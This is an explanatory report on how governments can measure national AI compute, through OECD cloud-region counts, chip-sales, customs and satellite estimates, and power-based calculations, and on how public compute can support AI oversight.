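# National compute indices and public compute capacity as tools for government oversight of AI

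## What compute is and why governments want to count it and own it

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the hardware that supplies it. Governments that want to oversee AI can estimate how much compute is on their territory and who holds it. A regularly updated estimate of this kind is a national compute index. Governments can also buy or rent compute for their own staff and for researchers. Public compute is machines that a government owns, rents, subsidises or reserves for public bodies, researchers or chosen firms. Most existing counts and public machines were created for economic and science policy, and using them to supervise AI companies is a newer and less settled idea.

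### Chips, clusters and units

Most AI work runs on accelerators, which are chips specialised for the huge numbers of parallel calculations inside an AI model. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to render images and adopted by AI researchers for training around 2010 to 2012. Google has accelerators called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Many accelerators wired together form a cluster, which Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, define as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system. Clusters sit in data centres, and cloud companies rent out much of their capacity over the internet. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which a company rents out computing capacity.

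Accelerators are used for both training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as the model processes vast amounts of data. Inference, which means running the finished model, takes far less compute each time, and a single copy may need only a few dozen chips. But popular models have millions of users, so the total compute used for inference is large. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. A country's total compute therefore includes both machines that train new models and a larger number that serve customers.

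A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is roughly one addition or multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures the amount of calculation in a training run. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures the speed of the hardware in operations per second. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing speed. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, which are calculations on low-precision numbers. By that measure, about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips match one H100. Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, had about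 a million Trainium2s at the end of 2025, or about 670,000 H100-equivalents.

An H100 performs nearly 2 × 10^15 of these operations a second at its peak. In principle, the whole site could perform 5 × 10^26 operations, the size of the Grok 4 run, in under five days. Real training takes several times longer, because chips spend time waiting for data and much training uses 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed. Peak speed is also a rough guide to inference, which depends a good deal on memory and the links between chips. In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI proposed an index that accounts for both.

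AI companies usually bill users by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. This roughly charges them for the compute behind each answer. Whether a tester pays for tokens or for chips depends on who can run the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on suitable machines of their own. Only the developer and its chosen partners can run a closed-weight model, so an outsider must use the company's service or negotiate access.

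Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might give a model a hundred hacking exercises and record how many it completes.

### Two tools for a regulator

A government can use an index to learn how much AI compute is in the country and, in the better versions, where it is and who owns it. Public compute lets officials evaluate a model themselves or give machine time to independent researchers who have no commercial stake in the result. Neither tool replaces the other, because even a perfect register of data centres would not show whether a given model can help someone build a weapon, and a regulator with its own supercomputer might not know that a new developer has appeared.

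The phrase "national compute index" has no settled legal definition, and products with similar names measure different things. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* tracks public, private and national clusters and counts how often AI papers cite particular chips. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* belongs to a series that benchmarks national capacity so that political leaders can plan for demand. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), indexes government-backed AI projects.

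AI compute capacity has no widely used definition, according to the OECD's *Measuring compute capacity*, which describes it as including everything from supercomputers to a data scientist's laptop. In this report, a national compute index means any regularly updated measure of the AI compute in a country, whether a total, a category or a ranking.

### From monitoring AI to governing compute

The case for counting compute as a form of oversight started as a broader complaint that governments lacked information about AI. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads. They had nothing comparable for AI, and convened experts when a problem came up. Whittlestone, at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, at Anthropic, proposed that governments build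 a permanent capacity to measure AI repeatedly, so that they could see changes.

Compute is a small part of the paper, which mostly concerns deployed systems and research progress, with examples such as bias in face recognition. But one suggested pilot project would track what share of the key inputs to AI (talent, data, computing resources) each actor controls, so that policymakers would know whom they might need to regulate. Whittlestone and Clark also suggested watching where large amounts of compute are in use as an early warning. They reasoned that, for language models, the computing power used in development is directly related to the potential for benefit and harm. They also wanted governments to estimate the cost of leading experiments from published papers. If the cost of compute rose ten or a hundred times, they argued, public funds should still allow some researchers to work at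 that scale. This is close to an argument for public compute, though they made it as a point about science funding.

Whittlestone and Clark said in a footnote that they did not want governments to have privileged access to company information, only what an ordinary customer could get. This makes early warning difficult, because a cloud company's customers cannot see what its other customers are training. Published papers helped when laboratories still described their training runs, but they help less now. Governments that want early warning have since turned to legal reporting duties, which often apply only above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold.

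The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, made the first large attempt to measure national compute. It set up a task force of about 30 policymakers, researchers and industry specialists under Keith Strier, a vice president of Nvidia. According to *Computation as a National Resource*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the task force planned to survey government agencies and national AI clouds but leave out military systems and commercial services. That scope is sensible for a government planning its own investment, but it would have made the survey nearly useless for oversight, because companies train the most capable models in commercial data centres.

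The same article observed that companies selling processing power have an incentive to encourage governments to improve their scores on such metrics, because governments do so by buying hardware. Whittlestone and Clark had similarly predicted that if governments did not build measurement schemes, private firms would fund schemes that fitted narrow commercial interests. Commercial interest was also present in the OECD's work, although it was not a private scheme and officials sat alongside the industry members.

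The task force's work led to the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), a planning framework for governments. Its central finding was that no country had sufficient data on its AI compute or a targeted plan for it, which it described as a risk to "domestic economic goals". Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, was by then a co-chair of the expert group. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, helped draft the blueprint, and a year later he was a lead author of the fullest statement of the case for oversight.

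That statement is the paper by Sastry and colleagues. Its nineteen authors came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, and they did not all endorse every idea in it. They argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, for four reasons.

- **It is detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a large data centre costs up to several billion dollars and needs permits and a power connection. Someone could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site. And finding the building does not reveal which models run in it, or whether it does AI work at all.
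- **It is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. Data and algorithms are different, because once someone publishes them anyone can copy them at almost no cost.
- **It is quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Nobody can measure a research team's talent that way.
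- **Few suppliers make it.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. At the time of the paper Nvidia had over 90% of the market in designing GPUs for data centres.

Chip design has become somewhat less concentrated since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs, which the chip company Broadcom supplies, doubled in one quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents.

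Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute in AI governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who develops and uses advanced AI, and how. Allocation means changing who gets compute, and so which AI systems people build. Enforcement means preventing or responding to rule violations, for instance with chips that cannot connect to enough other chips for a large training run. Most of the enforcement ideas are speculative, and neither an index nor a public supercomputer enforces rules.

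A national compute index is a modest form of visibility. Sastry and colleagues think that public information about hardware is usually enough to show roughly which companies and countries have a lot of compute. They call this method coarse-grained and insufficient on its own, and also discuss compulsory reporting, a chip registry and privacy-preserving ways to monitor what a data centre is computing.

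Public compute falls mainly under allocation. The paper's leading example is government supercomputers and the decisions about who may use them. It discusses at most length using allocation to steer development, for instance by giving machine time to defences against cyberattacks before the threats mature. It links allocation to oversight only briefly, noting that when academics lack compute and leave for industry, fewer people are left to verify companies' claims. When a government or a university uses public machines to test a model, allocation also produces visibility. This takes people who know how to run the tests as well as hardware.

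How long compute will stay useful for governance is open to dispute, because better algorithms and chips steadily lower the compute and money needed for any given capability. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues of their longer paper, says that how much this weakens compute governance depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters more. If the worry is the most capable models of the day, governing compute works for as long as more compute produces more capability, because few organisations can afford the largest runs. If the worry is a fixed ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, more people can afford it every year, and many will be too small to notice. An index of large data centres is much better suited to the first worry.

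### Growth, sovereignty and oversight

Most governments became interested in compute for reasons other than oversight. Sastry and colleagues found in early 2024 that existing policy mostly served geopolitical aims, namely helping one's own country thrive and keeping adversaries from misusing the technology. According to CNAS, 90% of the computing power for developing and deploying frontier AI is in the United States and China. Companies hold most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A country that depends on foreign data centres risks price rises, espionage or political interference, and attempts to reduce that dependence are usually called "sovereign AI". The founders of public research machines such as the UK's AI Research Resource and the US National AI Research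 Resource wanted to narrow the gap between what companies and universities can afford.

These aims require different information. An economic planner wants to know whether domestic firms and universities have enough compute, and how much they can use. A regulator needs to know which companies own and use the few largest clusters. At New Carlisle, for example, a register of owners would list Amazon, but the developer whose models a regulator would want to examine is Anthropic. The OECD describes how Thailand and Indonesia spread small AI clusters across their universities to widen access. This may be excellent education policy, and it raises the national compute total, but it has almost no bearing on the oversight of frontier models.

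A science ministry can judge a supercomputer by how many researchers it serves and what they discover, and can treat a queue of several months as a sign of demand, but an evaluator who must test a model soon after its release cannot wait that long. A public purpose also does not guarantee safe use. Sastry and colleagues expect most academic and non-profit users to do beneficial work, but they warn that without proper oversight, subsidised compute can carry the same risks as AI development in general.

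## Counting cloud data centres: the OECD method and national rankings

The OECD's 2023 blueprint is mostly a guide to measuring compute and contains few measurements of its own. Each government should be able to say how much AI compute the country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with other countries. The OECD groups the things to measure under capacity, effectiveness and resilience.

Capacity covers the supply of compute and the demand for it, now and in the future. Effectiveness means whether people can use the compute well, which depends on skilled staff, regulation, research and the cost of access. Resilience covers the location and ownership of the hardware, its supply chains, and the energy and water it consumes.

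An annex to the blueprint lists possible indicators, which the expert group was still discussing when the blueprint came out. Some describe hardware, such as a cluster's processors, memory and power consumption, its scores on standard speed tests, and how much of its capacity is in use. Others cover skills and policy, such as the number of students on relevant degree courses or how often a national AI plan mentions compute. The figures on ownership, power and use would be most useful to a regulator. But companies hold those figures, and the OECD found that companies sometimes treat them as commercially sensitive.

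The finding that no country had sufficient data comes from expert interviews and a review of existing datasets, not an audit of each government. A survey of 118 people with some knowledge of AI compute is consistent with it. Only 27% said they measured their AI compute capacity, while 22% used some metrics irregularly, 31% did not measure it, and the rest did not know. A ministry that asked organisations for their figures would therefore find that many could not provide them.

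The blueprint also leaves each government to define "domestic" compute, which might or might not include a data centre that a foreign company runs in the country, or one abroad that the country's researchers use. Many data centres do work other than AI. Google reported that machine learning accounted for less than 15% of its energy use from 2019 to 2021, though that share has surely risen since.

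### How the count works

Two years later the OECD put one part of the blueprint into practice. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for counting the places where anyone can rent AI chips. "Public cloud" here means a commercial service open to all paying customers, not a government-owned one. *The geography of AI compute*, the OECD's summary of the paper, explains that public clouds are easier to measure than private clusters or government machines, whose operators often publish no data. It gives three reasons why the chips' location matters: nearby machines respond faster, data centres bring jobs and investment, and a government can enforce rules on machines within its jurisdiction.

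The method comes from an October 2023 pilot census, which Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) published as *Compute North vs. Compute South*. The census had five steps.

1. They listed every cloud region that six large providers offered on their websites and customer interfaces. The six were Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China.
2. They placed each region in a country. Providers name regions after a nearby city, so a database of world cities gives an approximate location. Customers have to choose a region when they order AI computing, which is why the list is public at all.
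3. They recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each region: the H100, A100 and V100, and the H800 and A800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. They left out Google's TPUs and other custom accelerators for practical reasons.
4. They sorted the chips by use. The A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2023 counted as relevant to training. The V100 of 2017 counted as more suitable for running finished models.
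5. They classed each country by the best chip available there. Countries with training chips form the "Compute North", countries with only V100s the "Compute South", and countries with no public cloud GPUs the "Compute Desert".

The United Kingdom shows how this works. The six providers had six regions there. Two of them offered GPUs, and both of those had A100s as well as V100s, but no H100s. One region with A100s is enough for the top class, so the UK belongs to the Compute North, along with the United States. Some other countries from the census give a sense of the range:

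| Country | Cloud regions | With GPUs | With H100s | With A100s | With V100s | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 | Training |
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 | Training |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Training |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Training |
| Switzerland | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Running models |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

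Worldwide, the census found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. Of the 30 countries with GPUs, 17 had training chips and 13 had only V100s. The United States and China together had 49 of the 101 regions with GPUs. Among the OECD's 38 members, 13 had training chips, four had chips only for running models, and 21 had neither.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a Compute North country could use its position to shape AI development, for example by requiring an audit of the algorithms and data before a training run starts in a local cloud region. They give no example of a government doing this, and their explanation of where chips are located gives a reason to doubt that it would work. Cloud companies concentrated their best chips in the United States partly because developers elsewhere could send training jobs there with little loss of performance. A developer could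 likewise avoid a British audit by training abroad, unless another law kept the data in Britain. A rule on running models would be harder to avoid when users need quick responses, as with voice assistants, because distance slows the service.

### The count today

The OECD has since automated the count for its OECD.AI website. A program queries the interfaces that customers' software uses to order computing, and retrieves the types of machine on offer in each availability zone. An availability zone is a subdivision of a cloud region and may contain one or more data centres. The data cover seven providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the European company Exoscale. The OECD plans to add others, including Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave. For now the gaps are serious, because Huawei was in the pilot and Oracle is one of the five companies that, by Epoch AI's estimate, hold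 most of the world's AI compute.

The OECD now sorts chips into four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train models, fine-tune them (adjust a finished model with further training) and run them. Tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run models, tier 3 chips can only run them, and tier 4 chips are not useful for AI. The list includes TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, whose absence was a large gap in the pilot. Each zone gets the tier of its best chip, so a zone with a few A100s is in the same tier as one full of Nvidia's much newer B300s.

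One of the published indicators, the share of a country's zones in each tier, is easy to misread because it measures the mix of a country's cloud services, not their size. In the pilot's figures, which are for regions, Israel's only region offered A100s, so 100% of its regions were fit for training, compared with at most 22 of 27 (81%) in the United States.

The OECD acknowledges that the data show only whether a type of chip is available, and it wants to add estimates of energy use and data centre capacity. It also advises caution when comparing versions of the data, because providers often change their offerings. An important purpose of the work was to supply data for *The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026), which combines many indicators of national AI capability and tracks how governments are carrying out the OECD's recommendation on AI. A rough measure is reasonable for that use, but a regulator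 who wanted to spot a new training cluster would need much more detailed data.

### Territory, owners and chips

A cloud region in London may belong to an American company and run on chips designed in California and made in Taiwan. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) therefore divides compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

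The census used the pilot's method to cover nine providers with roughly 70% of the global market, adding the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud to the original six. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that it found 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators. These 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training and nine of which had hardware only for running models. The United States had 26 of the regions with accelerators, China 22 and the European Union 27.

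These numbers are not directly comparable with the pilot's. The count of Chinese regions with GPUs fell from 27 in 2023 to 22 in the new census. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one in 2023, but in 2025 Brazil was the only South American country that still had any. Providers may have withdrawn hardware, or the researchers may have stopped counting the oldest chips. A government should check which providers and chips each edition covers before treating the change as a trend.

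Far fewer countries do well when ownership counts too. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have data centres on their territory that are owned by domestic companies. The UK is not among them in this dataset because none of the nine providers is British. The researchers note that smaller local providers may add substantial capacity in some countries. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart that draws on the Oxford data, reports that only the United States and China have accelerators from domestic suppliers, and that American chip companies' share is over 95%.

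Hawkins and her co-authors say that the most relevant level depends on what a government wants. Territory usually matters most for a regulator's legal reach, because a state has authority within its borders and the officials to enforce it there. A British regulator could demand records from an American-owned data centre in Britain on that basis. Territory is also the most useful level for countries that are neither home to the leading AI developers, as the United States is, nor a market too large for them to give up, as the European Union is.

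Ownership provides another route, mainly for the United States, because international law allows a state to claim authority over its own companies when they act abroad. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American law enforcement can get a warrant for data that a US company holds, wherever the data centre is. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this reach, using public sources up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of the value was 56%. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of the value of all projects.

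The 48% figure is rough because Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for compute and could not identify any operator for projects with 36% of the total value. If some of those operators are American, the US share of the sample is higher. The estimate for Chinese companies, 5% of the value, is probably too low because public information about projects in China is scarce.

Richardson and colleagues criticise the pilot census, and the Tony Blair Institute's benchmark, for equating a data centre's location with national control. The criticism is fair, although the pilot had already listed providers' nationality as a subject for further research, and two of the three levels in a later paper by the same team concern companies. A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, because two governments can claim authority over the same building. The result then depends on their power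 to enforce the claim, on international agreements and on what the company decides to do.

A chip supplier's own government can restrict exports before the chips leave, but the supplier's nationality gives most regulators no legal authority. Once the chips are in a foreign data centre, the operator is a more practical point of contact, which is why Richardson and colleagues describe operators as a complement to export controls.

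### Servers and supercomputers

The benchmark from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, covers 67 countries and relies heavily on data from the market research firm Omdia. It measures the conditions for building and using compute as well as the machines. The 2024 edition added server growth, demand for AI skills, clean energy availability and energy independence. The benchmark also draws on countries' supercomputers, planned data centres and contributions to open-source software.

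This breadth is less useful to a regulator than to a political leader deciding what to build, because a country can improve its position by opening a wind farm or training more programmers, without adding any accelerators. Server counts are also a poor guide to AI capacity. The Institute observes that Switzerland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Canada have been replacing large numbers of inefficient servers with fewer machines designed for AI. Their AI compute can therefore rise while their server counts fall.

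Some of the Institute's figures are closer to what an overseer needs. It reports that the United States had announced 5,796 megawatts of data centres for the following three years, more than the known total for all the other countries in the study except China. Unlike a list of cloud regions, this figure at least measures size. But announced projects can fail, and the figure includes data centres that will do no AI work.

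The TOP500 is older and simpler. Since 1993 it has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations. Anyone can add up the entries by country, as the Tony Blair Institute and the OECD have done. The resulting ranking depends heavily on whether one counts machines or adds up their speeds. In the OECD's analysis of the November 2022 list, China had the most machines, with 162 to the United States' 127, but the United States led in total speed with 44%, followed by Japan with 13% and China with 11%. Even total speed is a doubtful measure of what a country could train, because a single job cannot run across several supercomputers.

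Linpack also tests chips on high-precision 64-bit numbers, which matter for weather forecasts and physics, whereas AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. A chip that is excellent for AI can therefore score badly on Linpack.

The larger problem is that owners submit their machines voluntarily. According to the Tony Blair Institute, China refuses to declare its new supercomputers. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) counts only 40 Chinese systems on the November 2025 list, but an AI model researched and wrote this blog post, and its publisher did not check every figure. If the count is right, China's entries have fallen by three quarters in three years, while the country was investing heavily in AI. A regulator has even less reason to trust such a list at home, where a company that wants to avoid notice can choose not to enter.

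### Chips per region and private clusters

The most important number missing from the cloud counts is the number of chips in each region. For the pilot census, Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from the large cloud companies, but none could or would give a figure. They said the number of GPUs varies greatly between regions, and some have so few that only a handful of customers can use them at once. They generally agreed that American regions were likely to have more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, so a proper count would probably widen the American lead.

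Estimates from chip data suggest that counts of cloud regions miss large differences in the size of sites. In the 2025 census, the United States had 26 regions with accelerators and China had 22. Epoch AI's estimates, as index.vn reported them, give the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. Epoch AI also includes chips outside the public cloud, but the gap is so large that most of it must come from the size of the sites.

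The other large gap in a census of chips for rent is private clusters. Meta trained its Llama and Llama 2 models on its own clusters, and in early 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of investing in 340,000 H100s and A100s. The Tony Blair Institute reports purchases by company, including 462,000 H100s and H800s that Microsoft ordered in 2024, but a buyer's worldwide total does not show which countries the chips are used in. The TOP500 now includes some private AI clusters, including ones from Microsoft and the cloud company Nebius, but the four fastest machines on its November 2025 list were all at government-funded laboratories. A year earlier, the Tony Blair Institute had noted that xAI's new Colossus cluster would have 2.5 times as many GPUs as Frontier, then the top-ranked American supercomputer.

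The cloud counts also leave out government computers. Finland was in the Compute Desert in 2023, with one cloud region and no GPUs for rent. But it also had LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs from the American company AMD. Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought LUMI was large enough to be a serious alternative to commercial clouds for developing AI. The TOP500 lists LUMI but counts all of it as Finland's, although a group of European countries paid for it and shares its use.

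Some owners also have a reason to stay out of a public catalogue. One expert in the pilot study suggested that if advanced chips were reaching China despite American export controls, they were probably going into private clusters. A public cloud company that openly offered them would risk its business with Nvidia.

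## Estimating national totals from chip sales, customs records and electricity

The cloud counts leave out the number of chips, which Epoch AI estimates from company accounts, trade statistics, news reports and satellite images. Its methods miss different things and sometimes share inputs, so anyone who quotes an Epoch figure needs to know which method produced it.

### Chip sales and ownership

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. It takes Nvidia's revenue from computing products, subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, and uses the company's comments to investors to split the rest between chip models. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For the H100 and the closely related H200, revenue of about $126 billion and an average price of about $30,000 imply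 roughly 4.2 million chips.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million of these chips outside China, and 3 million of the next generation, called Blackwell. Compared with these figures, Epoch AI's model was slightly high for the older chips and about 15% low for Blackwell, which is a good result for a calculation with so many guessed prices.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute. There is less evidence about the rest. For Amazon, You and colleagues estimated 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips, based on 1.3 million at two large data centres, which they judged to be about half of the total. For Huawei, they combined other analysts' figures to estimate about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China.

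Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts the chips it counts into H100-equivalents. The top of a typical 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The database covers only the largest chip designers and does not subtract retired chips. It counts chips once they are ready to install, which may be months before anyone switches them on. As a cross-check, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* compares the memory and other parts that the estimated number of chips would need with estimates of how much suppliers made.

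Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) then divides the chips among their owners, using financial disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and evidence about particular data centres. The 71% share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025 comes from this dataset. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's compute, and almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

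Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) covers only who owns AI chips, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate dataset on who uses them. A list of owners does not show where the chips are, so estimating a national total requires other evidence.

### Customs and production records

Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, mounting the processor and its memory together as a finished unit. Most chips then have to cross a border to reach a data centre, and customs officers record the shipment. Epoch AI's database, launched in October 2026 and updated on November 12, combines customs records from around the world with domestic production figures. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

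The American share has been rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the launch, says the United States acquired 78% of the compute that countries added in the first half of 2026. It also says China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of the compute is much smaller because it relies more on weaker chips.

Customs data can cover private clusters that no cloud catalogue lists, but they are hard to use. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calculates that US net chip imports must equal about 15% of the world's chip production. Yet the United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, when world chip exports were around $800 billion. Many chips arrive inside servers and other finished products, so an analyst must also track those products and separate AI servers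 from ordinary computers. Trade totals also count some chips twice. The UN's statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, so a chip shipped from one to the other counts as another export.

Malaysia shows how ambiguous a trade figure can be. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, and asked whether Malaysia was building a cloud industry or passing chips on to China. It was probably doing both. One Malaysian site, DayOne Nusajaya, grew from about 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared both countries' customs records and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6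 billion of exports to China.

### Lists of known clusters

An older method is to look for clusters in published sources. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supercomputers*, ran automated web searches for phrases such as "GPU cluster" and used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the clusters mentioned in the articles. They added entries from the TOP500 and from companies that rent out GPUs, and searched by hand for each cluster's owner, location, and type and number of chips. If a cluster's performance was unpublished, they estimated it by multiplying the number of chips by the chips' rated speed.

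The July 2025 edition listed over 500 clusters, and Pilz and colleagues estimated that these provided 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. They rated how certain they were that each cluster existed roughly as described, and anonymised and rounded the Chinese entries to protect their sources. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the listed clusters' performance and China had 15%. Companies held 80%, up from 40% in 2019.

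Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is broadly representative despite uneven reporting. Federal Reserve staff (2026) were more cautious when they used Epoch AI's cluster data alongside trade statistics. They treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound, and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

### Satellite images and power

Epoch AI also investigates the biggest sites individually. It estimates a site's power capacity from satellite images, permits and public statements, then converts that into compute using the energy efficiency of the chips the company behind the site mostly buys. A few owners, including the owner of the two Colossus sites in Tennessee, have disclosed their chips.

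At the end of March 2026, Epoch AI's list covered 5.2 million working H100-equivalents, or 26% of the world's total. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first and concentrated on the United States, so it may have missed a large site elsewhere. For sites that have held the record for size, it expects the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time, and the date to be within three months. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months. Nusajaya's estimated 280,000 H100-equivalents therefore has a range of about 190,000 to 420,000.

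Estimates can also be wrong about when capacity comes online. Amazon said that its New Carlisle site would have a million Trainium2 chips online by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's early estimates agreed. Epoch AI's later table gives the site 470,000 H100-equivalents at that point, and 690,000 (about a million Trainium2s) in late March 2026. The chips may well have been on site in December, but a regulator using the early estimates to judge what was running would have dated the full million about three months too early.

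### From megawatts to chips

Anyone who knows a site's power supply can do a rough version of this calculation:

*number of accelerators ≈ power available ÷ power per accelerator, including its share of the surrounding equipment*

An H100 is rated to draw up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the total rated power of its chips, because the servers, network and cooling also need electricity. That comes to about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, so a 100-megawatt site can power about 71,000 H100s.

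The 100 megawatts here is the supply to the whole site. Companies often quote IT power instead, which leaves out cooling and electrical losses. Sastry and colleagues put 20,000 H100s at more than 25 megawatts before cooling, or a little over 1.25 kilowatts each. At that rate, 100 megawatts of IT power supports just under 80,000 H100s. Confusing the two kinds of power would make the chip count wrong by more than a tenth.

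The type of chip makes a larger difference. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, is rated to draw about 1,000 watts and performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

| In a 100 MW site | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power per chip | 0.7 kW | 1 kW |
| Power with overheads | 1.4 kW | 2 kW |
| Number of chips | 71,000 | 50,000 |
| Compute in H100-equivalents | 71,000 | 115,000 |

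A regulator who estimated from a data center's power use, assuming H100s when the chips were B200s, would overstate the number of chips by more than 40% and understate the compute by nearly 40%. The same power also supports more compute each time the owner replaces the chips with newer ones, and satellite images would not reveal the change because no new building is needed.

The rule gives sensible answers for known cases. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, and Pilz and colleagues put its power at 280 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. They may have used similar assumptions, however. Worldwide, 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 28 gigawatts if they were all H100s and about 17 if they were all B200s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the actual draw in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state.

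### World totals and growth

Chip designers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes they take about three months to enter service. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimated that the total stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reported in October 2026 that the compute of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

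These findings are compatible, because Emberson measured the whole stock and included 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. The most recent estimate of the stock's growth, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is lower, at 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate held from the end of 2025, the world had about 33 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. At that rate, a six-month-old national count would miss nearly 40% of the current total in a country whose compute grows as fast as the world average.

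The largest operating site is Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and does not expect any site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counted over 60 sites on Epoch AI's list in July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents. That total includes sites under construction, so it is not comparable with the 5.2 million H100-equivalents that were operating in March.

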